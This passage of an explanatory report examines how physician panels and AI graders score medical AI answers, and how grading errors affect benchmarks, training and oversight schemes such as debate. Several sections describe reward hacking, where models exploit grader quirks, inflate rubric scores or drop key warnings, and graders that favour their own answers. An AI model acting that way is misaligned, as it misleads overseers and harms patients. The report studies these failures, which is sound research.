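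The next table gives accuracy, with kappa in brackets. For the puzzles and emergency cases, which use the 0-to-5 Bond scale, a score counts as accurate if it is within one point of the physicians' score. For the other tasks, it must be within 10%.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal* puzzles | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
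| Diagnostic reasoning | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 71% (0.86) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 75% (0.58) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 87% (0.72) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |

Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B on every task, by 4 to 15 points. PrecepTron matched or exceeded the physicians' accuracy on three of the five tasks, but exceeded their kappa only on the puzzles. On emergency cases, training raised accuracy from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60. At least one of the untrained leading models matched or exceeded PrecepTron's kappa on every task except the puzzles.

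The accuracy figures also favor the automated graders, because the researchers compared the graders with the physicians' agreed or average scores but compared the physicians with each other. The one-point margin ignores the difference between a 4 and a 5 on the Bond scale, though only a 5 means that the list includes the correct diagnosis. A grader that turned every 4 into a 5 would lose no accuracy by this measure, but it would inflate the number of cases that a model appears to solve.

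PrecepTron's main achievement is bringing a small model close to much larger ones with a few dozen cases or fewer. Much of the improvement may come from learning how strict the physicians were. On diagnostic reasoning, GPT-5's average score was 15 points below the physicians' average, so it could have ranked the answers well and still missed the 10% margin most of the time.

### Learning one panel's standards

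Fitting a grader to physicians' scores assumes that those scores are right. Physicians gave answers to the *New England Journal* puzzles an average score of 88%, well above the averages from all three leading models. Training moves the grader's scores towards the physicians' whether the models were too harsh or the physicians were too generous.

For example, in one experiment GPT-5 was given only the opening words of each case. For a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart, it listed an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disturbances as possible causes. Her actual diagnosis was an abnormal opening between her esophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of treatment for a rhythm disturbance. PrecepTron gave the list a 5. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment and suggest that it may reflect leniency in the physician grades used to train PrecepTron.

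The same problem limits what PrecepTron's reproduction of earlier studies can prove. The researchers used it to rescore answers from five published studies, excluding the cases it was trained on. It reproduced all the main findings, including that GPT-4 did well on diagnostic puzzles and that o1 performed as well as physicians in the emergency department. But PrecepTron had learned from the physicians who graded those studies. If they had shared a mistaken preference for long lists of diagnoses, a well-trained grader would have learned it too and reproduced the findings that depended on it. The researchers acknowledge that PrecepTron reproduces each study's grading standard and does not independently judge the medicine.

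They also propose a good use for this limitation. Researchers could train a second grader on a different panel, such as specialists instead of generalists, or local physicians instead of a national group, and rescore the same answers. A grader trained on physicians who think "call your doctor" is an adequate warning about breathlessness would pass the amlodipine answer, while one trained on stricter physicians would fail it. If a model beats doctors under both graders, the choice of panel probably doesn't explain the result. If the result changes, it depends on the panel, and researchers still have to find out which panel is right.

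### When the model and the panel differ

Bassett and colleagues asked whether a jury of three models agrees with a physician panel more closely than other physicians do. The jury scored all 300 diagnoses that the first panels had scored, and a second panel rescored 30 of them. The correlations below measure how similarly two sets of scores rank the diagnoses, while kappa also falls if one set is stricter than the other.

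| Agreement with the first panels on | Jury: correlation | Second panel: correlation | Jury: kappa | Second panel: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Other possible diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury did better throughout, but its lead on diagnosis and safety almost disappears when agreement is measured by kappa. The sample of thirty cases is also very small, so the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.40 would run from about 0.05 to 0.66. The second panel saw only the first panel's conclusions and the model's output, not the patients' records. This setup suits a language model comparing two texts better than it suits physicians, who normally judge a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and test results.

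The jury was also about one point stricter than the panels on a five-point scale. The researchers corrected this with a formula that raises the jury's scores to the panels' average without changing their order. The correction reduced the spread between the best and worst results from 29% to 13%, because many scores moved up towards the maximum of 5.

Another part of the study suggests that the panels were not always right. The most senior specialists reviewed the 20 cases in which the models and the first panel disagreed most, and the researchers report that this review favored the models' diagnoses. The cases were unusual because they were chosen for disagreement, and the senior specialists knew both answers. But if the specialists were right, the jury had marked good diagnoses as poor ones, because it was instructed to score every diagnosis against the first panel's.

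Automated graders can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, published in July 2026, two clinicians and four models judged whether the same 50 answers to incomplete patient messages showed appropriate uncertainty. The clinicians found it in 52% and 70% of the answers, Grok 4.3 in 66%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 72%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 80% and GPT-5.5 in 84%. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both. If only the more lenient clinician had graded the answers, most of the automated graders might have seemed about right.

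Combining models did not clearly improve agreement with the stricter clinician. Accepting an answer when at least two of the four models approved it gave a kappa of 0.30. Grok alone reached 0.55, and requiring all four to approve gave 0.56, although the intervals overlap too much to rank these methods. The stricter clinician still rejected 26% of the answers that all four models approved, so agreement among models can't replace a check against clinicians.

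The leading models were stricter than physicians on the *New England Journal* puzzles, as was the jury in South Africa, but the four models were more lenient about missing information. Researchers can't assume that an automated grader errs in one direction, so they have to measure its strictness on each task.

### Favouring their own answers and rarely abstaining

An automated grader may score its own answers too high. Philipp and colleagues had five models grade their own answers and compared the results with the average verdict of models from other families on the same answers. Four of the five scored their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than the other models did, while Qwen3-4B scored its own 4 points lower. A bias of 16 points could change the ranking, since the two best models were 9 points apart.

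These figures may overstate favouritism, because a model that is lenient with everyone will also be lenient with itself. In the missing-information study, GPT-5.5 approved its own answers 16 points more often than the other graders did, but the gap fell to 11 points after adjustment for its general leniency. Across all four models, the study found a preference for answers from the grader's own company (p = 0.04, the smallest value the test could produce). GPT-5.5 ranked second for avoiding overconfident answers when it was the only grader, and third when only the other companies' models graded it.

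A model can also favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. If it has incorrectly learned that a drug treats a disease, it may name the drug when answering and then accept it when grading. The same error affects both steps, so instructing the model to be impartial wouldn't help.

Other studies found no such preference. Buckley and colleagues saw no systematic pattern on four tasks, and Bassett and colleagues saw none in their jury. Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's models still ranked highest in NOHARM when Claude or Gemini was the grader. Since the size of the problem seems to vary with the task and the models, using a grader from a different company is a sensible precaution. Bokov and colleagues instead used GPT-OSS-120B, which was also one of the eight models it graded. It came second for final reports, which they warn may reflect self-preference.

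Automated graders also seldom abstain from judging an answer. In MedQADE, physicians abstained more often on harder questions, but seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and the two that agreed best with physicians never abstained. The two weakest graders abstained on 4% and 6% of answers, but not much more often on harder questions.

Researchers who want physicians to check doubtful grades therefore can't rely on the automated grader to flag them. Disagreement between models may work better. In the missing-information study, ten answers each had the approval of two or three of the four models, and the stricter clinician approved only two of those ten. Sending such answers to a clinician would catch many doubtful grades, but it would miss the eight answers that all four models approved and the stricter clinician rejected.

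### Steady graders or a steady average

Some researchers see close agreement with a consensus as a sign that models are more consistent graders than people. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), an automated grader judging whether diagnoses were correct matched the consensus of senior physicians 100% of the time, while individual physicians matched it 92.67% of the time on average. The paper suggests that the model acts as a "standardized evaluator" without the fatigue and personal variation of human graders.

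This is plausible when a question has a clear answer, such as whether two names refer to the same disease. A tired physician may misread a name, and a consensus removes most such errors. But models' scores also vary between runs. Bassett and colleagues ran their jury 30 times on three diagnoses, and in some cases a model's scores split evenly between 3 and 4.

Close agreement could also mean that the model has learned what most physicians would say. Suppose 80% of physicians would pass the amlodipine answer. Two physicians chosen at random would agree about it 68% of the time, while an automated grader that always passes it would agree with a randomly chosen physician 80% of the time. The grader would match physicians better than they match each other, even if the 20% who object were right about the danger.

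Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 on HealthBench reflects a limit set by the physicians' disagreement. Disagreement does set a limit, since even a grader that always gave the majority's verdict would agree with a randomly chosen physician on only 78% to 87% of cases, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few cases or spread over all of them. But the limit doesn't show how much of GPT-4.1's shortfall comes from its own mistakes. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest testing automated graders on the cases that split physicians. Researchers would first need more physicians to grade those cases, because with only two per case, any verdict on a split case matches exactly one of them and the test would reveal nothing.

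To tell whether an automated grader is better than a physician panel or just consistently reproduces its average opinion, researchers need answers whose faults they know about independently of the panel. Some evidence suggests that automated graders struggle with such answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6's ability to validate medical concepts, in which its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 for ordinary concepts and 0.24 for altered ones. Farrow and colleagues planted medical errors in HealthBench answers. If physicians graded those answers without being shown the changes, researchers could compare them directly with automated graders. An automated grader that caught wrong doses most physicians missed would be a better judge than they are, while one that also missed them would agree closely with the panel despite being wrong.

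## What errors in expert grades do to test scores and training

When a study treats physicians' grades as correct, a model loses a point each time it is right and the physicians are wrong. How much this distorts its score depends on how often the physicians are wrong and whether the model makes the same mistakes.

### Test scores

Suppose a model judges whether each of many answers is safe for the patient, and researchers compare its verdicts with a panel's reference labels. Let a be the share of verdicts the model gets right and r the share of labels that are right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

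Measured score = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

If 85% of a panel's yes-or-no labels are right, a perfect model scores 85%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 78% if its errors are independent of the panel's, but 95% if all its errors match the panel's.

| Model | Verdicts that are right | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, with independent mistakes | 60% | 57% |
| As accurate as the labels, with independent mistakes | 85% | 74.5% |
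| More accurate than the labels, with independent mistakes | 90% | 78% |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% |
| More accurate than the labels, wrong only where the panel is wrong | 90% | 95% |
| Copies the panel, mistakes included | 85% | 100% |

Label errors matter most once models are as good as the graders. When the weak model disagrees with a label, the label is wrong only about one time in five. When the 90% model with independent mistakes disagrees, the label is wrong about three times in five, so most of the model's apparent mistakes are the panel's. Label errors can also distort comparisons with doctors, because a doctor who trained in the same way as the panel may share its mistakes and so outscore a model that is right more often.

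Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found probable errors in the answer key of MedCalc-Bench, which tests how well models calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. The key came mostly from GPT-4 and a set of scripts, not from physicians, but a wrong key has the same effect whoever wrote it. The researchers had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer without seeing the original, and kept the results on which at least four agreed or nearly agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

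Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original key, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new one. On the 887 questions with a new answer, a model that always gave that answer would have scored about 68% against the original key. If the new answers are right, two of the four models had already scored about as high against the original key as a perfect model would.

The new key also has mistakes. Three physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed answers, one physician per answer, and their results matched the new key on 37 and the original on 10. The tested models may also share some of Gemini's mistakes, in which case the new key overstates their accuracy.

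### When rankings survive

Many studies only need to find out which model is better, and noisy labels can still be used for that. With labels that are 85% right and independent mistakes, the formula simplifies to 0.15 + 0.7 × a, so a more accurate model always has a higher expected score. The expected gap between two models' scores shrinks by 30%, which researchers can make up for with more questions. Separating a model that is 90% accurate from one that is 85% accurate as reliably as with perfect labels takes a little over three times as many questions, if each model answers its own random sample.

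This defence depends heavily on the panel's mistakes being independent of the models' mistakes. The panel is wrong on 15% of all questions, so if the mistakes are independent, it will also be wrong on 15% of the questions that the 85% model gets wrong. If that overlap rises to 27%, the 85% model scores 78%, level with a 90% model whose mistakes are independent of the panel's. If the overlap is any higher, the worse model ranks first. The earlier study of skin images that both dermatologists and AI models misread suggests that such overlap does happen. Repeating a study with a similar panel, or with an automated grader such as PrecepTron that learned from the same physicians, can't rule it out.

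### Random mistakes in training

Developers also use grades to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose a right answer should earn 1 and a wrong answer 0, but the grader flips the score at random with probability η. A right answer then earns 1 − η on average and a wrong answer earns η. The difference is:

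(1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η

If right answers should score 1 and wrong answers 0, flipping 15% of the scores reduces the difference between their averages from 1 to 0.7, and flipping 40% reduces it to 0.2. Right answers still score higher on average, so the model learns to prefer them, but more slowly. At 50% the averages are equal and the model can't learn from the scores which answers are right, and beyond that it learns to prefer wrong answers.

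Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a more general version, in which the difference is 1 minus the share of wrong answers the grader accepts minus the share of right answers it rejects. They predict that as long as this difference is positive, random errors slow training but don't change its final result. They also trained a small model to write Python programs, and its accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

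Other experiments support much of this, with limits. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in automatically scored training. In one, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and a model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped. Slower learning also matters when the computing budget is fixed. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, models reached about 15% or 16% when the difference was cut to 0.3, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

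By this reasoning, mistakes that physicians share do more harm in training than ordinary disagreement between them. If every split in the HealthBench grades that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed came from a random slip, each physician would be wrong about 13% of the time, and the difference in reward would still be about three quarters of its full size. Shared mistakes don't appear in the split rate, because physicians who make the same mistake agree with each other.

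### Shared mistakes in training

A panel might make no random errors but wrongly believe that telling patients with breathlessness to seek help the same day is alarmist. It would fail every answer that gives this advice and pass those that advise less urgency. If 10% of questions involve breathlessness, 90% of the panel's grades would be right, the same as for a panel that flips 10% of its grades at random.

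Grades from the two panels would produce very different models. With random flips, the right answer earns an average of 0.8 more than the wrong one on every kind of question. With the shared mistake, it earns 1 more on most questions but 1 less on those about breathlessness. A model trained on the second panel's grades learns to give the man with swollen ankles the milder warning, and more questions graded by that panel make it do so more consistently. A majority vote would not help, because the graders all make the same mistake.

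*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes from controlled experiments that the harm from a grader's systematic errors is hard to predict from its overall error rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader of simple arithmetic problems that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". After training with this grader, the model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. When the grader instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model had learned to produce whatever triggered the mistake. When a mistake of this kind occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

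Gupta and Joshi also cite work in which training with AI graders that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If the mistakes had been random and equally common in both directions, a grader with 81% accuracy would still have scored right answers 0.62 higher on average than wrong ones. The most likely explanation is that the less accurate graders' mistakes followed a pattern.

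The MedCalc-Bench answer key contained mistakes of this kind. One script double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. To measure the effect on training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of the same small model on 4,593 questions, one with the original answers and one with the new. Both copies scored 28% on the 50 physician-checked questions at the start. In the last part of training, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9%.

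The model learned something even from the flawed key, which supports the case for tolerating errors. The 13.5-point difference is still a large loss, but it is less certain than it looks. The researchers chose those 50 questions because the two keys disagreed most on them, and their interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points is too narrow for a test of only 50 questions. On all 887 questions, the difference was 8.7 points, measured against the same kind of label used to train one of the copies.

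### Training on rubric scores

Medical advice rarely has a single right answer, so developers have started to train models using an automated grader's rubric score as the reward. This method raises rubric scores. In *ClinAlign*, for instance, training on physician-edited rubrics produced better HealthBench results than training on the unedited drafts. But HealthBench is also a rubric test, so a gain there doesn't show that clinicians would prefer the new answers.

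In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked whether better rubric scores meant better answers. They trained a small model on about 12,500 medical questions, then had three leading language models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they couldn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

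The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Farrow and colleagues found a related gap when they planted wrong doses in HealthBench answers and the score usually did not fall. If a right and a wrong dose earn the same reward, training does not steer the model towards the right one.

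A weak automated grader makes this worse. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in training, the three judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met early on, and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The result with and without the rubric came from the stronger grader, so better grading did not make up for what the rubric left out.

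*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger split. After rubric training, a small model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physician-written consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case.

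The researchers had already found the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by an average of 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. On these averages, a model could earn a higher reward by dropping the warning about breathlessness and mentioning an electrocardiogram.

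Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped. Grouping related criteria helped more. An answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in the group and avoided a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the consensus criteria then reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

Neither of these studies had clinicians compare the trained and untrained models' answers, so both results could partly reflect biases in the language models that judged them. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) did include this comparison in *ResidencyRL*, and the result agreed with the rubric scores. They trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations in which patients often withheld important facts. The automated score for managing the patient's condition rose from 3.98 to 4.52 out of 5. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the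 trained model in 87.6% of 97 cases.

The reward in this study may explain the better result. The automated grader knew each simulated patient's true diagnosis and took off points for dangerous actions, invented information and overlong conversations. No experiment has tested which of these differences mattered. The clinicians' preference is also itself a set of grades. It was strongest for how completely the model gathered information (90.7%) and weaker for whether its treatment plan was appropriate (75.3%). Clinicians may value thoroughness for the same reasons as the people who designed the reward. In simulations designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the trained model still missed warning signs 31.5% of the time, down from 45.5%.

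Other projects check only one part of the process. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) compared its training grader with doctors' labels on 200 items and found an F1 of 0.81, but a grader that applies poor criteria correctly can still reward bad advice. *ConRub-Med* (2026) builds rubrics from criteria on which several language models agree, which should remove one model's quirks but not the mistakes that the models share. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

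### Confirmed diagnoses and later events

Some medical questions have answers that do not depend on a grader's opinion. The most useful are cases where a biopsy, an operation or a later test has established what was wrong with the patient.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has had the most prominent test of this kind. Liévin and colleagues describe the 2025 version, in which the system worked through 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asking questions and ordering tests while a gatekeeper released the findings. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes the study published in *Science* that month. On very hard *New England Journal* cases, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

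A shared preference among graders for long or confident answers can't easily explain gaps of this size, because the correct diagnosis was fixed before anyone answered. Someone still has to decide whether a differently worded diagnosis counts as the same disease, but that is a much narrower judgment than deciding how good an answer is. The results are weaker evidence of whether the system would have treated the patients well. Published cases also tend to be unusual and to have ended with a clear diagnosis. If the man's ankles improve on a lower dose of amlodipine, he may never have a heart ultrasound, and his case would not enter such a test.

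Even a confirmed diagnosis can rest on expert opinion, because pathologists decide what a biopsy shows. A breast biopsy is a reliable check for invasive cancer but a weak one for atypia, because pathologists often disagree about atypia.

Hospital records provide weaker evidence. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) split each patient's record partway through the hospital stay. A language model with access to the later part wrote a question, an answer and a rubric, while the model being trained received only the earlier part. The trained model's score rose from 75.3% to 84.9%, but only 2.7 points of that gain came directly from training, and the rest came from blending the trained model with the original.

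A patient's later care shows what the doctors chose, but not that it was the best choice. Nagar and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by excluding patients who died or returned to hospital within two years. This makes the recorded care more likely to have been sound, but it also removes many of the patients for whom a better decision would have mattered most. The trained model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, which suggests that a rubric tied to real events can still reward length.

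### Following patients

The most direct check is to give some patients or their doctors access to an AI system and compare the patients' outcomes with those of similar patients without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that flagged possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no detectable difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

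The physician reviewers may still have been right. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if the doctor makes a small mistake, so a real improvement in care can be hard to see in their recovery. But the result shows that fewer errors, as judged by physicians, and better health are separate findings, and that a study needs to measure both.

Measuring an AI system's effect on rare harms requires very large trials. If 2% of patients come to serious harm and the system halves that rate, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Trials that measure patient outcomes are therefore better suited to checking whether a grading method predicts real benefit than to testing every new model.

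### Auditing the answer key

Researchers can also check the reference answers, which is necessary even when specialists write them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from experts in many fields. FutureHouse (2025), a research organisation, estimated in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong* that published research contradicted 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

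The exam's makers probably contributed to this by keeping questions that leading models had been marked wrong on, since a model will nearly always be marked wrong when the key is mistaken. Suppose experts write a wrong answer to 5% of questions, and models correctly answer 80% of all questions, whether or not the key is right. The models then fail 19% of the questions because they make a mistake and 5% because the key is wrong. If the makers keep only the failed questions, the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to about 21%. Any medical benchmark that discards the cases models get right runs the same risk.

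These errors mattered little when *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the exam, because the best model scored 8%. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. At that level, wrong answers in the key could account for many of the model's apparent mistakes.

The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. Comparing this score with Fable 5.2's doesn't show how the refinement affected scores, because the models differ. That would require testing the same model on both versions under the same conditions.

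An audit is only as reliable as the evidence available to the auditor. An auditor can use a published formula to settle a risk score or a paper to settle a point of chemistry, but one who disagrees with a panel about whether a warning was urgent enough only adds another opinion. Ye and colleagues send physicians only the most disputed answers, which saves the physicians time but misses any answer that the old and new keys get wrong in the same way.

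### Questions without an outside check

Most answers to patients mix facts that researchers can check with choices that they can't.

| Question about the advice | Possible outside check | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| What disease does the patient have? | Biopsy, operation or later test | Whether the finding explains the symptoms |
| Is the dose or risk score right? | Official dosing information or a published formula | Whether the drug or score suits this patient |
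| Does the treatment work? | Randomised trial | Whether the result applies to this patient |
| How soon should he see a doctor? | Follow-up of similar patients | How many unnecessary visits are worth one emergency caught early |
| How many tests should he have? | Rates of missed disease, complications and cost | How much uncertainty to accept |
| Is the tone right? | Whether patients understand and follow the advice | How to balance reassurance, frankness and warmth |

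For the man with swollen ankles, follow-up data could show how often patients like him turn out to have heart failure. If one in 500 did, one physician might still want all of them seen the same day, while another might think 499 unnecessary visits too many. Neither would have made a factual mistake. More data could narrow their disagreement about the risk, but they would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

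Researchers can count the cancers that a scan finds and the patients it harms, but those counts don't determine how many needless scans are worth one early diagnosis. If a benchmark gives a point for every extra test, its designers have made that judgment, and a model trained on its scores will learn it as if it were a medical fact.

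## Oversight schemes that depend on expert judges

Most schemes for scalable oversight still need an expert at some point. The expert's task varies by scheme, so disagreement between experts over a grade affects each scheme differently.

| Scheme | What the expert does | What the scheme assumes | What a split grade does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing oversight with non-experts | Supplies the answer that the non-experts should reach | The answer is right | Non-experts lose points for siding with the dissenting experts |
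| Debate between models | Judges the debate, or supplies the answer used to check the judge | One side is right, and the truth is easier to defend | Both sides can argue honestly, so the judge's own preference picks the winner |
| Breaking a task into parts | Judges each part | The parts are easier to judge than the whole | The disagreement moves into one of the parts |
| Partitioned supervision | Says whether one particular option is correct | Specialists rarely reject the right answer | Some rejections remove the right answer, and a good model's score drops sharply |

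### Testing oversight with non-experts

Researchers test an oversight method on questions that experts can answer and the participants can't, because they couldn't check the participants' verdicts on questions that nobody can answer. The participants answer with an AI system's help, and the researchers compare their verdicts with the experts' answers. If the method works, experts might one day use it to supervise a system that knows more than they do.

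Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two such tests. In the first, 192 people from an online recruitment site each answered four two-option questions: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about it and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

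Participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards. If they had accepted the model's answer every time, they would have scored 75%.

Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit. The arguments seemed to help on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

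The questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong matter most for oversight, because a supervisor adds nothing by approving answers that were already right. Each of the 192 participants had one such question, and only 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. On the remaining questions, participants were right about 82% of the time. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had supported the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had gotten the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

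The second study gave people more time and let them look things up. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 questions. For each, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. That group scored 73% and the other 74%, so neither did better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers. After the research, both groups were more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

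Both models are now very old, but people would be more tempted to accept a stronger model's answers without checking them. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. On factual questions, the participants did worse when their conversation with the assistant went beyond one exchange. Some of their success may have come from answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which stops helping once the model can answer everything they can.

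Domain experts checked the answers in the second study. A few mistakes in the answer key would not have changed the results much, but they would with better models. If a model is right 95% of the time and 5% of the experts' answers are wrong, independently of the model, about half of the model's apparent mistakes are actually mistakes in the key. A participant who accepts the model's correct answer in one of those cases counts as having been fooled.

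A contested answer causes a different problem from a wrong one. For the amlodipine answer, a test scored against the majority's view measures whether participants share the majority's idea of acceptable risk.

### Debate, and what happens when the advisers agree

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the theory that exposing a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

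Debate can settle a dispute only if one side is wrong. Suppose two models debate whether "call your doctor if you feel breathless" is a strong enough warning for a man with swollen ankles. One can truthfully say that his tablets are the most likely cause, and the other can truthfully say that missing heart failure would be far worse than an unnecessary visit. The debate may usefully show the judge what the dispute is about, but the winner depends on the judge's own tolerance for risk, and a model trained on such verdicts will learn that tolerance.

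*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative in which the two advisers try to settle their disagreement. In each round, they identify the point their disagreement depends on, then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge reads the whole exchange.

The researchers assume that one adviser starts with the right answer, that both are honest and that the judge is less capable than at least one of them. They acknowledge that a dishonest adviser could defeat either format. They took very hard multiple-choice questions, many of them scientific, and kept 620 on which the advisers disagreed and one was right. The adviser pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were small language models, so the results don't show how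 human judges would do.

| How the judge reached an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two advisers who argued independently | 57.0% |
| After the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| Accuracy of the stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Since one of the two advisers was always right, a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Debate therefore did not help these judges choose between the two answers. Disagreement resolution did much better, but on average it was less accurate than taking the stronger adviser's first answer. It did better than that baseline with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 (67.6% against 64.9%) and much worse with GPT-4o and Claude (56.5% against 64.4%). This isn't a decisive objection, because a judge wouldn't always know which adviser was stronger, but any oversight method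 should be compared with this baseline.

The method's main weakness is what Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, in which both advisers settle on a wrong answer. When the advisers agreed, GPT-4o-mini as judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on theirs. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions, yet more than a third of the final verdicts were wrong, so most of the wrong verdicts came from agreement traps. In each trap, an adviser abandoned a correct initial answer. The advisers also often reported high confidence in wrong answers, so their confidence did little to help the judge spot errors.

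The experiment kept only questions on which the advisers disagreed, so it excluded those on which both started with the same wrong answer. In real use, if both advisers wrongly treat a mild warning about breathlessness as enough, the judge sees two capable systems agree and approves the answer.

With stronger judges, and GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, debate came out ahead by about 3 to 4 points. Resolving disagreements thus helps most when the judge is weak, but weak judges are also the least able to notice when the advisers have made the same mistake.

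### Breaking a task into parts

A supervisor who can't judge a long piece of work may still be able to judge its parts. A developer could divide the work, have people or AI assistants check each part, and combine the verdicts.

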